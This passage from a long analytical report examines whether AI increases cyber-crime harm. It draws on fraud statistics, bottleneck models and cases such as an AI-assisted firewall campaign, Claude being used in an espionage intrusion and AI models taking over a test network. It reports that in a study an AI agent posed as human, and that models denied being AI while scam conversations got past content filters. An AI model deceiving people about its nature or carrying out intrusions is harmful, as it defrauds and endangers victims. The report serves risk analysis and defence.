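Figures for the later stages of an attack are more informative. In 2025/2026, 19% of businesses reported a cyber crime, a narrower legal category than a breach or attack, and about 3% reported fraud that resulted from a breach or attack. Roughly one in 14 of the businesses that noticed a breach or attack reported such a fraud. The cyber-crime rate was 22% two years earlier, and DSIT regards it as broadly stable. A large rise in successful attacks on British businesses should have pushed the rate up, unless the victims failed to notice them.

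### Where the losses grew

Phishing in the narrow sense accounts for little of the doubling in losses reported to the FBI. The next table compares phishing and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, with two kinds of scam that grew much more.

| Type of complaint | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
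| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 191,561 | $19m | $216m |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | $2.95bn | $3.05bn |
| Investment scams | 39,570 | 72,984 | $4.57bn | $8.65bn |
| Fake technical support | 37,560 | 47,794 | $0.92bn | $2.13bn |

Total losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025. Phishing and business email compromise together account for less than 4% of that increase, and investment scams for almost half. In the typical investment scam the FBI describes, the criminal contacts the victim by text message, social media or a dating app and then wins their trust over a long time.

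Losses from business email compromise, which a clerk's stolen mailbox makes possible, grew by only 3% in those two years, even though cheap, fluent emails ought to help most with this crime. Attempts may be growing faster. Fortra, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, saw 88% more requests for fraudulent wire transfers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, with an average demand of $61,732. Fortra attributed much of the rise to a single gang with a large network of accounts for receiving the money. Its figures cover only requests, so they don't show how many companies paid.

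Phishing complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, but the losses reported in them rose more than elevenfold, so the average loss per complaint went from about $63 to $1,130. Phishing may have become more profitable. People may also have stopped reporting emails that did them no harm, or a few very large losses may have entered the category. An attack that starts with a phishing email and ends in a false invoice probably appears under business email compromise instead.

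British data are the clearest sign that attempts are growing faster than successes. The 140% rise in phishing attempts that BioCatch reported came in the same year that losses from fake invoices, fraudsters posing as chief executives, and other impersonation scams fell to record lows. UK Finance also reported that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Unauthorised fraud means payments the customer didn't approve, such as those made with stolen card details or logins. Losses from it fell 5% to £703.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026).

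Attempted fraud, counting both stopped and stolen amounts, rose about 6%, from about £2.25 billion in 2024 to £2.38 billion in 2025. Banks stopped 67% of it by value in 2024 and just over 70% in 2025. That small improvement was enough to reduce losses even though attempted fraud grew. However, the banks were reporting on their own defences, and repeated attempts on the same account may inflate the amount stopped.

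Losses from payments that victims were tricked into approving, by contrast, rose 19% to £576.4 million. Romance, purchase and investment scams all reached record highs, and 66% of fraud in this category began online. *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* (Tennant, 2026) reports that the total number of fraud cases has risen 31% since 2023. Losses grew only 9% over the same period, so the average loss per case fell from roughly £380 to £315. UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account as a case and leaves out failed attempts, so the rise in cases is a rise in successful fraud.

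### How much phishing AI writes

Several widely repeated figures suggest that AI now writes most phishing. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, reported that AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early 2025. KnowBe4 found some use of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, reported a 14-fold rise in AI-written phishing.

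These figures are hard to reconcile. If Hoxhunt's 14-fold rise refers to a share of all phishing, that share must have started at about 7% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. A starting share that low fits poorly with the 80% figure unless the companies looked at different periods or emails, or defined AI use differently. "Some use of AI" could include both a fully automated campaign and an old template whose grammar a criminal corrected with a chatbot.

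Analysts have to infer AI use from indirect signs, as Microsoft and Huntress did, and such tests miss some AI use and wrongly flag some human work. If AI wrote 30% of phishing emails, a detector that recognised 90% of those but wrongly flagged 20% of the rest would label 41% of all phishing emails as AI-written. The error can also grow if human criminals start copying the smooth style of AI-written emails.

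Even a perfectly measured AI share of phishing emails would not show how often those emails succeed. If AI writes 80% of phishing emails and those emails cause 80% of compromises, they succeed as often as the others. If they cause 89% of compromises, each is about twice as likely to succeed as an email written without AI, and if they cause 67%, about half as likely. The comparison also requires the AI share of compromises, which the three headline figures don't include.

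The FBI's figures, which come from victims' complaints, are much lower. Only 803 of its 191,561 phishing complaints in 2025, or 0.4%, mentioned AI, as did 135 of its 24,768 complaints about business email compromise. Victims seldom know how a criminal wrote an email, and the FBI thinks many people who lose money to investment scams don't realise that AI was involved. The true share could be almost anywhere between 0.4% and 80%.

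Phishing complaints that mentioned AI reported an average loss of about $12,800, compared with $1,080 for those that didn't. This difference doesn't show that AI makes phishing more lucrative, because people who lose a lot of money have more reason to investigate what happened. Only 803 complaints mentioned AI, so a few large losses could also produce the whole difference.

### Software flaws as a parallel

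Clubic reported in November 2026, citing the security company VulnCheck, that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also rose.

If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws include about 1,400 that attackers used, while 50,000 would include 700. We would expect this increase if the volume argument were right. The share would have had to fall to about 0.7% for the number of exploited flaws to stay constant.

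But the number of recorded flaws doesn't measure attempted attacks, because companies and independent researchers find many flaws in order to fix them. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, which defenders use too. If defenders find a flaw first and install the fix quickly, the count rises even though their systems are safer. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims, since criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

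The 1.4% figure for 2026 will probably rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn, although they sometimes don't need more time. KnowBe4's *Voice Phishing is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* quotes Mandiant's estimate that, among flaws that have been exploited, the average time to exploitation has dropped to minus seven days, meaning exploitation typically began before a fix was available.

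One case from Mandiant's report shows both patterns. In early 2025, at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP knew about it. After SAP issued a fix in April, Mandiant's colleagues at Google tracked six more groups using the same flaw against organisations that hadn't installed the fix.

Breach data suggest that defenders are struggling with the number of flaws they have to fix. Verizon found that the typical organisation had 50% more flaws to fix from the American government's list of those known to be exploited than a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches, up from the 20% that DomainTools (2025) quoted from the previous edition of Verizon's report.

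So software breaches may have grown along with volume, while phishing's share of breaches did not change. One plausible reason is that a mail provider can block a phishing campaign for all its customers at once, but each organisation usually has to install its own software fixes. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they don't cover the surge that VulnCheck recorded in 2026.

### How a few large losses distort the figures

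Florêncio and Herley warned in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that loss estimates can depend on a handful of answers. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000, truthfully or not, adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Exaggerations don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

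The figures in DSIT's survey are similarly skewed. Businesses that suffered cyber crime experienced a median of three crimes in the year but a mean of 19, because a minority of heavily targeted firms raised the mean. DSIT multiplied that mean by the number of affected businesses to get its national estimate of 5.19 million cyber crimes. Using the median instead would give about 800,000. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, while 5% of these incidents cost £4,000 or more each. DSIT acknowledges that a survey of this size can't measure rare, very costly incidents well.

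The FBI adds up complaints without scaling them to the population, but a single large case can still noticeably change its totals. In 2025, criminals used business email compromise to trick a city government office in Oregon into sending more than $6 million. A loss of that size recorded as phishing in 2023 would have raised that year's phishing losses by a third.

Many victims never appear in these figures. Only 40% of British businesses that identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the company. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the FBI calls its loss figure "artificially low" because it usually excludes lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount. The trend is still usable if the share of victims who report stays the same from year to year, but falling stigma or a new reporting rule could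 raise that share and make crime appear to surge when it hasn't.

Reported losses can also be too high when they include money that is later frozen or recovered. The FBI and its partner banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to steal in 3,900 cases in 2025. The Oregon city's bank was able to recall the city's $6 million because the receiving bank had already frozen the account after another victim complained.

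Security companies mostly count the attacks that their products detect. A company's count therefore rises when it improves its product or signs up more customers, even if criminals do nothing new. Attacks that get past every product are left out, although they are the most likely to succeed.

### What would isolate the effect of AI

Comparing losses over time can't show whether they would have grown faster or slower without language models, because other things also changed after 2022. More accounts used MFA, criminals adopted device-code phishing, and British banks had to start reimbursing most victims of approved-payment fraud, which gave the banks a stronger reason to prevent it.

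A large mail provider could make a much better comparison, because it can see both the email and any later hijacking of the account. It would collect AI-written and human-written phishing emails that came from similar senders in the same weeks and led to the same kind of login page, and compare the number of compromised accounts per thousand delivered messages. To do this well, it would need to detect AI-written text with known error rates and include phishing that it discovered only after an account had been hijacked.

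That comparison would measure the effect of better writing. To measure the effect of saved labour, researchers would have to compare criminals who search stolen mailboxes with AI and those who search by hand, counting the thefts per hundred compromised accounts in each group.

None of the series in the first table contains either comparison, because they don't consistently record who or what wrote each email. The field experiments varied the writer, and some assigned emails at random, but they stopped before anyone lost an account. The remaining evidence is expert judgment. Mandiant reported that attackers were using AI more, especially in the early stages of an attack, but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Verizon found that criminals used AI mostly for familiar methods. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques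 that were rare in existing malware. Both judgments concern attacks up to the end of 2025, before EvilTokens went on sale.

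## Attacks in which cheap scale does pay

Losses from investment scams reported to the FBI have grown far more since 2023 than losses from business email compromise. Both crimes can start with a cheap message, but an investment scam also takes weeks of conversation with each victim, and AI can now handle much of that conversation. It isn't clear from the FBI's figures whether AI caused the difference, but they are consistent with cheap attacks producing more victims when AI relieves the binding constraint, the scarcest input, which limits how many attacks succeed.

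### Finding the scarcest input

Suppose a gang of scammers needs replies from people who might pay, staff to talk to them, and bank accounts to receive the money. The table uses invented numbers to show how many thefts a month the gang's supply of each would allow.

| Change | Replies | Staff time | Bank accounts | Actual thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Ten times the messages | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
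| Chatbot does the work of ten times the staff | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Both | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 200 |

In the second row, sending ten times the messages produces no more thefts, because the staff already have more replies than they can answer. In the third, a chatbot quadruples the thefts before the shortage of bank accounts stops the growth. Real limits are less strict, since a gang can usually buy more of a scarce input at a higher price. But a forecast based only on the cost of messages would have wrongly predicted a tenfold rise in the second row and missed the increase in the third.

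### Firewalls with weak passwords

A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how an attacker, probably one person or a small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet and protected with weak passwords and no second proof of identity, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

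Software could already try common passwords on thousands of devices before language models existed, so the main limit was probably skilled labour, not the number of attempts. The attacker got a file of settings and passwords from each firewall, and someone had to interpret it and plan the next step inside that particular network. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write the tools and the plans. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and judged that the campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

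In the cases AWS confirmed, the attacker copied a network's complete database of passwords. The attacker also went after backup systems, which criminals often do before they demand a ransom, but AWS doesn't report that anyone paid one. Some of the firewalls belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer victims than devices.

Better-protected networks mostly withstood the attacks. According to the attacker's own notes, attempts repeatedly failed because owners had fixed the flaws or closed off the services involved, and one victim's main systems were "well-protected". AI produced technically accurate plans, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from what was expected, and moved on to easier targets. The attacker lost little by giving up, because there were hundreds of other networks to try.

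AWS knows this because the attacker left the files on a server that anyone could open. A more careful attacker might do better and never appear in such a report. AWS also doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

As with software fixes, each owner had to secure their own firewall, and setting a stronger password on one protected nobody else's. This is probably why the attacker could keep finding new victims for more than five weeks. The number of vulnerable firewalls is still finite, and rival attackers will find the same ones. Scale helps the attacker here because it lets them reach every badly protected device. MFA on the login page would have stopped a guessed password from working.

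The same pattern may now be spreading. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

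Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that, three weeks before the warning, officials had said a surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the warning, because the attacks it described used old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, and some attackers may have switched to AI agents for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand. Martin gives no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown.

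### An espionage campaign with few successes

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used its model Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80–90% of the work, from studying the targets to gathering data for theft. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the attackers breached only a small number of the targets.

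Skilled staff are scarce even for governments. If AI does 80–90% of the work on each target and people do the rest, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. That produces five to ten times as many breaches only if the success rate stays the same and there are enough targets worth attacking. A spy agency that wants one company's designs, for example, gains little from breaking into other companies.

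A few breaches out of 30 could be a good result for spies, because one government ministry could be worth more to them than all 600 firewalls in the FortiGate campaign. Competition also hurts spies less than it hurts phishers, because a file, unlike money, is still there for other governments to take after the first has copied it.

Anthropic could see only attacks that used its own model, and it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. The report is therefore good evidence that agents can do most of the work in real intrusions, but weak evidence of how often such intrusions succeed across all models and attackers.

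### A hardened network for $168

The attackers in both campaigns struggled with well-protected targets. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, suggests that this could change. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network, and had not deliberately left a way in.

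| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A perfect score in 12 runs leaves some uncertainty, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12.

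Progress was fast. In April 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test network, which did have a planted way in. It succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords but started roughly where an attacker would be after an initial break-in. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which ordinary users can't do.

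Other features of the test may have made it harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no employees to deceive, which left fewer ways to get in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. The result doesn't show whether they could avoid detection on a live network.

Active defenders would raise the cost per compromise. If $168 were the average cost of every run, successful or not, a compromise would cost $1,680 at a success rate of 10% and $16,800 at 1%. Business email compromise complaints to the FBI in 2025 reported an average loss of about $123,000. A network takeover is a different crime, and the attacker would need a separate way to turn it into money. But even if defenders stopped 99% of attempts, computing costs alone would probably not deter an attacker who expected a payoff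 of that size, though the risk of arrest or of losing scarce accounts might.

In this test, AI made attempts more likely to succeed, which matters more than making them cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, did not get into the network in repeated runs, but the institute thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller improvement on other tests. In scenarios that require carrying out an attack from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On separate challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate on the hard ones rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the hardest.

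Small gains in reliability add up over a long attack. If an attack has ten steps and each works 88% of the time, the whole attack works about 28% of the time. Raising each step to 95% more than doubles that, to 60%. A higher success rate also gives defenders fewer attempts to notice. An attacker with a 27% chance per attempt needs five independent attempts for a 79% chance of at least one success, while an attacker with a 59% chance needs only two for an 83% chance.

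Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fuller access for security work. Criminals could eventually avoid those safeguards by using models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the AI Security Institute found such models were about seven months behind the leading ones on its simulated networks. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027.

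### Scams that take weeks of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal spends weeks or months winning someone's affection or friendship, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many of the people who write the messages are victims too, because criminal groups traffic them into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia and force them to work.

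Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, from trafficked workers to managers and money launderers. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims and built trust. Once a victim trusted them, they had to hand the victim over to senior staff, who took the money.

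Labour was clearly the expensive part of these scams. A trafficking survivor told the researchers that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200. Conversations took so much staff time that workers asked early on about each person's job, family and investment experience, and managers dropped anyone who seemed unlikely to pay. If conversations took less staff time, the scammers could keep more of these people, which matters because only a small share of those who reply end up paying.

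The researchers then tested whether a language model could build trust. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one an AI agent, believing that both were human. Participants reported trusting the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, while 18% complied with the human's.

If all 22 received both requests, about ten complied with the AI's and four with the human's. The true rates could be roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI is two and a half times as persuasive. It also lasted only one week and didn't test whether anyone would hand over their savings. It does show that people can talk to an AI for a week, take it for a person and trust it, which is enough to make the labour replaceable.

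AI companies' safeguards would not have prevented this. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested, because friendly messages look harmless until the scammer asks for money. The models also denied being AI when people asked.

In the Myanmar division, chatbots could take over the work of about 260 people, leaving about 40 to take the money, launder it and run the technology. If those 40 have time to handle twice as many victims, thefts could double before the group had to recruit or automate further. If they are already fully occupied, replacing the other workers would save money and reduce the risk of a police raid, but wouldn't add any victims.

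Interviewees said the groups already used language models widely, including for translation. Translation also eases the language barrier, because a worker who writes only Chinese can talk to victims who don't read it.

### What scams linked to AI earn

*Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that scammers stole a record $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chainalysis also compared scams whose operators had paid sellers of AI tools with scams that had no visible link to such sellers.

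| Measure | Link to AI seller | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets the figures as the same operation "reaching more people and converting more of them". It argues that networks had needed trained staff, which limited how many people they could work on at once, and that AI removed this limit.

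Each transfer brought in about $138 for scams with a link to an AI seller and $133 for those without, if the daily figures in Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates $17 billion worth of bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone* are averages of the same kind as the transfer counts. The linked scams earned more because they received more transfers of about the same size. We would expect this if AI let the same staff handle more victims. But one victim can make many transfers, so we can't tell from these figures how many people each scam reached or what share of them paid.

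AI may also not have caused the difference. Large, well-organised gangs have more money to spend on tools and would probably have earned more anyway. The comparison could also err in the other direction, because a scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays for one with a stolen card, would count as having no link. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* quotes Chainalysis' own, more cautious reading that the numbers "suggest" greater efficiency and "potentially broader victim reach".

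These scams still depend on moving the money. Chainalysis argued in testimony published by the Senate Aging Committee (2026) that police and regulators can make scams less profitable by cutting scam networks off from the financial system. Chainalysis sells the tracing data this would require, but its argument is consistent with the earlier evidence on money mules. If chatbots make conversation with victims nearly free, the accounts used to receive and launder the money may become the scammers' scarcest resource.

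### Text messages and phone calls

An ordinary text message has no equivalent of the DKIM signature that email filters check, and a phone number gives less information about its owner than an old, well-kept domain does. Providers of encrypted messaging apps can't read the messages. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed moved promising targets early on to these apps, where the safeguards of dating and social media sites no longer applied.

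Cheap mass messaging should earn attackers more where filters block fewer messages. One example is the fake toll text, which claims the recipient owes money for using a road. Garcia reports that the campaign targeted millions of Americans, and Chainalysis estimated that it took in $1 billion over three years, or about $900,000 a day.

Fluent writing can't explain much of this success. The messages were short, generic reminders of an unpaid toll, and criminals could easily write them without AI. Most drivers who use toll roads would find such a message plausible, so tailoring would add little. The toll scam therefore shows that mass messaging can still be very profitable, but not that AI made it so. The figures don't include how many texts the criminals sent or how many arrived, so the effect of weaker filtering remains a guess.

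Phone attacks have had a different limit, since a live caller can talk to only one person at a time. An AI that can hold a convincing call would ease that limit, as chatbots do for text. A cloned voice alone helps less because someone still has to make each call, though it might make the caller more persuasive, for example by imitating the target's manager.

Mandiant's figures for voice phishing cover only calls with a live caller, so they won't show when fully automated calls become common. They could fall while more people lose money to phone scams.

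Video calls are a smaller obstacle than they seem. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds seldom needed them, and that when they did, workers used face-altering software or had someone else stand in briefly. One person can handle the occasional calls for many victims, so automating the calls would probably add fewer victims than automating the daily messages.

### The cost of attacks that fail

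A failed attack can still cost the defender money. AI agents currently make a lot of noise on a network, and the NCSC counts this as an advantage for defenders because it makes the agents easy to detect. But someone has to decide whether each alert matters.

Failed attacks can help an intruder, even one who had nothing to do with them, by producing more alerts than defenders can examine. Suppose a company's security staff can examine 100 alerts a day and receive 80, one of which is a real intrusion, so they examine them all. If failed AI attacks add another 120, the staff can examine only half of the 200. If they can't tell in advance which alerts are serious, the chance that they miss the real intrusion that day rises from zero to 50%.

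Defenders also spend far more on these alerts than attackers spend causing them. If each alert takes ten minutes, the extra 120 take 20 hours, which costs about $690 at the American average wage. If the alerts came from AI-written phishing emails at four cents each, the attackers spent $4.80. Filters delete most phishing emails automatically, so few take ten minutes of anyone's time, and the ratio of defenders' costs to attackers' costs is far lower across all attacks. It is highest for the doubtful cases that software can't settle.

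More phishing can make a detector's alarms more reliable, as the earlier calculation showed, but that doesn't help staff who already have more alerts than they can read.

Many defenders will probably use AI to sort the alerts. But in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon considers autonomous defences too immature to rely on. If an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attacker loses a few dollars and tries again, but a mistake by a company's agent might lock out its own staff or shut down a working service.

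Software updates add to companies' workload even before anyone attacks. NCSC head Richard Horne said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Fixes that companies have not yet installed add to a backlog that was already growing in 2025.

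Some attacks do visible damage without giving the attacker lasting access. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold. If an AI agent overwhelms a shop's website with attempts and takes it down for a day, the shop loses that day's sales, but the outage wouldn't count as a compromise.

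## How risk models of AI misuse count volume

A lost day's sales, a paid false invoice and a stolen design are hard to compare, so formal risk models need a common unit, which is usually money. They then estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying four factors:

**expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attackers and their success rate, the estimate rises to $40 million. The volume argument concerns the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, and it fails to the extent that raising these lowers the success rate.

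### SaferAI's nine models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine such models, developed at the research organisation SaferAI. Their scenarios range from an amateur who uses phishing to divert an invoice to a state that steals missile designs.

Each model starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. The researchers took the baseline figures from security companies, police, government agencies and news reports, and an expert reviewed each model. The researchers divided the chance of success into steps using ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

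The researchers then estimated how each factor would change as AI improved on two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking puzzles and one of 40 real software flaws. For ransomware attacks on small firms, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, answer as five invented experts. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

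Most of the estimates of AI's effect come from an AI model, Claude. In the ransomware scenario, which both Claude and human experts assessed, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the experts'. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. The experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities, which the volume argument depends on, than about probabilities.

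According to the models, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In its explanations, Claude cited the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure. These reasons fit the evidence on sending limits and blocked domains, but they aren't independent support, because Claude may have learned them from similar published work.

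Volume can still matter a lot in these models because it also depends on the number of attackers. If AI triples the number of attackers and doubles the attempts each one makes, total attempts rise sixfold, with the growth in attackers contributing more. Murray and colleagues found the largest increases in total attempts in amateur phishing and in data theft with bought passwords.

Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimates depend on how well AI solves technical problems. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, one of the modellers conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation. A critic in the same discussion suggested asking experts directly about the final outcome. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

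### If success falls as volume rises

The four-factor formula doesn't lower the chance of success when attackers make more attempts. Estimators could account for such a drop when they choose their numbers, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't cover how defenders might respond. They left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would.

A simple calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose the chance that an attempt succeeds falls in proportion to *N*^(−*e*), where *N* is the number of attempts and *e* measures how quickly returns shrink. The number of compromises is then proportional to

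**N × N^(−e) = N^(1−e)**

The table shows the factor by which the number of compromises changes. In the last column, AI also makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed at any given volume. That increase is about the low end of the gain from tailoring in the German experiment.

| e | Ten times the attempts | A hundred times the attempts | Ten times the attempts, each 1.5 times as effective |
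|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 32 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

At *e* = 0, compromises grow in proportion to attempts, as in the volume argument. At *e* = 1, extra attempts produce no additional compromises, and any increase has to come from better attacks. Above 1, attackers as a group would compromise more targets by sending less. In the earlier example of a campaign that grew tenfold, *e* is 1 if the delivery rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and about 0.4 if it falls to 2%.

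Forecasters also have to predict how many more attempts attackers will make when costs fall. If *e* is 0.5 and the cost per attempt falls tenfold, a single attacker who maximises profit would make 100 times as many attempts and achieve ten times as many compromises. If *e* is 0.75, the same fall in cost would raise attempts about 22-fold and compromises only 2.2-fold. In practice, a shortage of trusted accounts or money mules would probably stop the attacker well before attempts rose 100-fold.

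None of the experiments or incident counts discussed so far measures *e*. Each person in the experiments received only a few messages, and the incident counts don't include the number of messages sent. Calculating *e* from trends gives contradictory answers. In Britain, attempted unauthorised fraud rose by about 6% in 2025 while losses fell by 5%, which would put *e* at about 1.9. The number of recorded software flaws doubled while the share that attackers exploited stayed the same, which would put *e* at 0. Neither figure is a real estimate, because the British data measure money rather than the number of attempts, defenders found many of the flaws, and defences changed over the same period.

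The effect of extra messages also depends on who sends them. A phisher who sends ten times as many may get his domains blocked. If the extra messages come from ten times as many phishers, they compete for the same victims. A mail provider could measure the first effect by comparing campaigns of different sizes from similar senders. It would need to measure the second by tracking how success changes as total phishing rises and falls, and separating that from the effect of changes in its own filters.

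### Asking which stage becomes cheap

In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack to study, including phishing.

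Ten security experts at Google estimated the resources needed at each stage to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, including the Equifax data breach and the NotPetya attack. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. On average, preparing the attack tools took 36%, researching the target 19% and delivering the attack 8%.

These shares limit how much an attacker can gain. If AI made the tools free and changed nothing else, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If research also became free, it would pay for about 2.2 times as many. Any larger increase would require savings at the other stages.

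The percentages are rough and come from some of the most damaging attacks of recent years, so they don't describe everyday phishing. The SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raised the final stage's average share from 11% to 17.6%.

For phishing, Rodriguez and colleagues list three bottlenecks: researching the target, creating the malicious link or attachment, and getting it to the target. They expect AI to help with research, writing and tailoring, but mention no help with delivery. The list leaves out MFA and the cash-out. An analysis of bottlenecks can mislead if it omits the later stages of an attack.

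The framework's test results are out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and attack more targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of a hardened test network suggests that AI can now also make difficult attacks succeed. But the method still works with newer models, and it draws attention to the scarce inputs that a message count leaves out.

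### Where estimates come out too high

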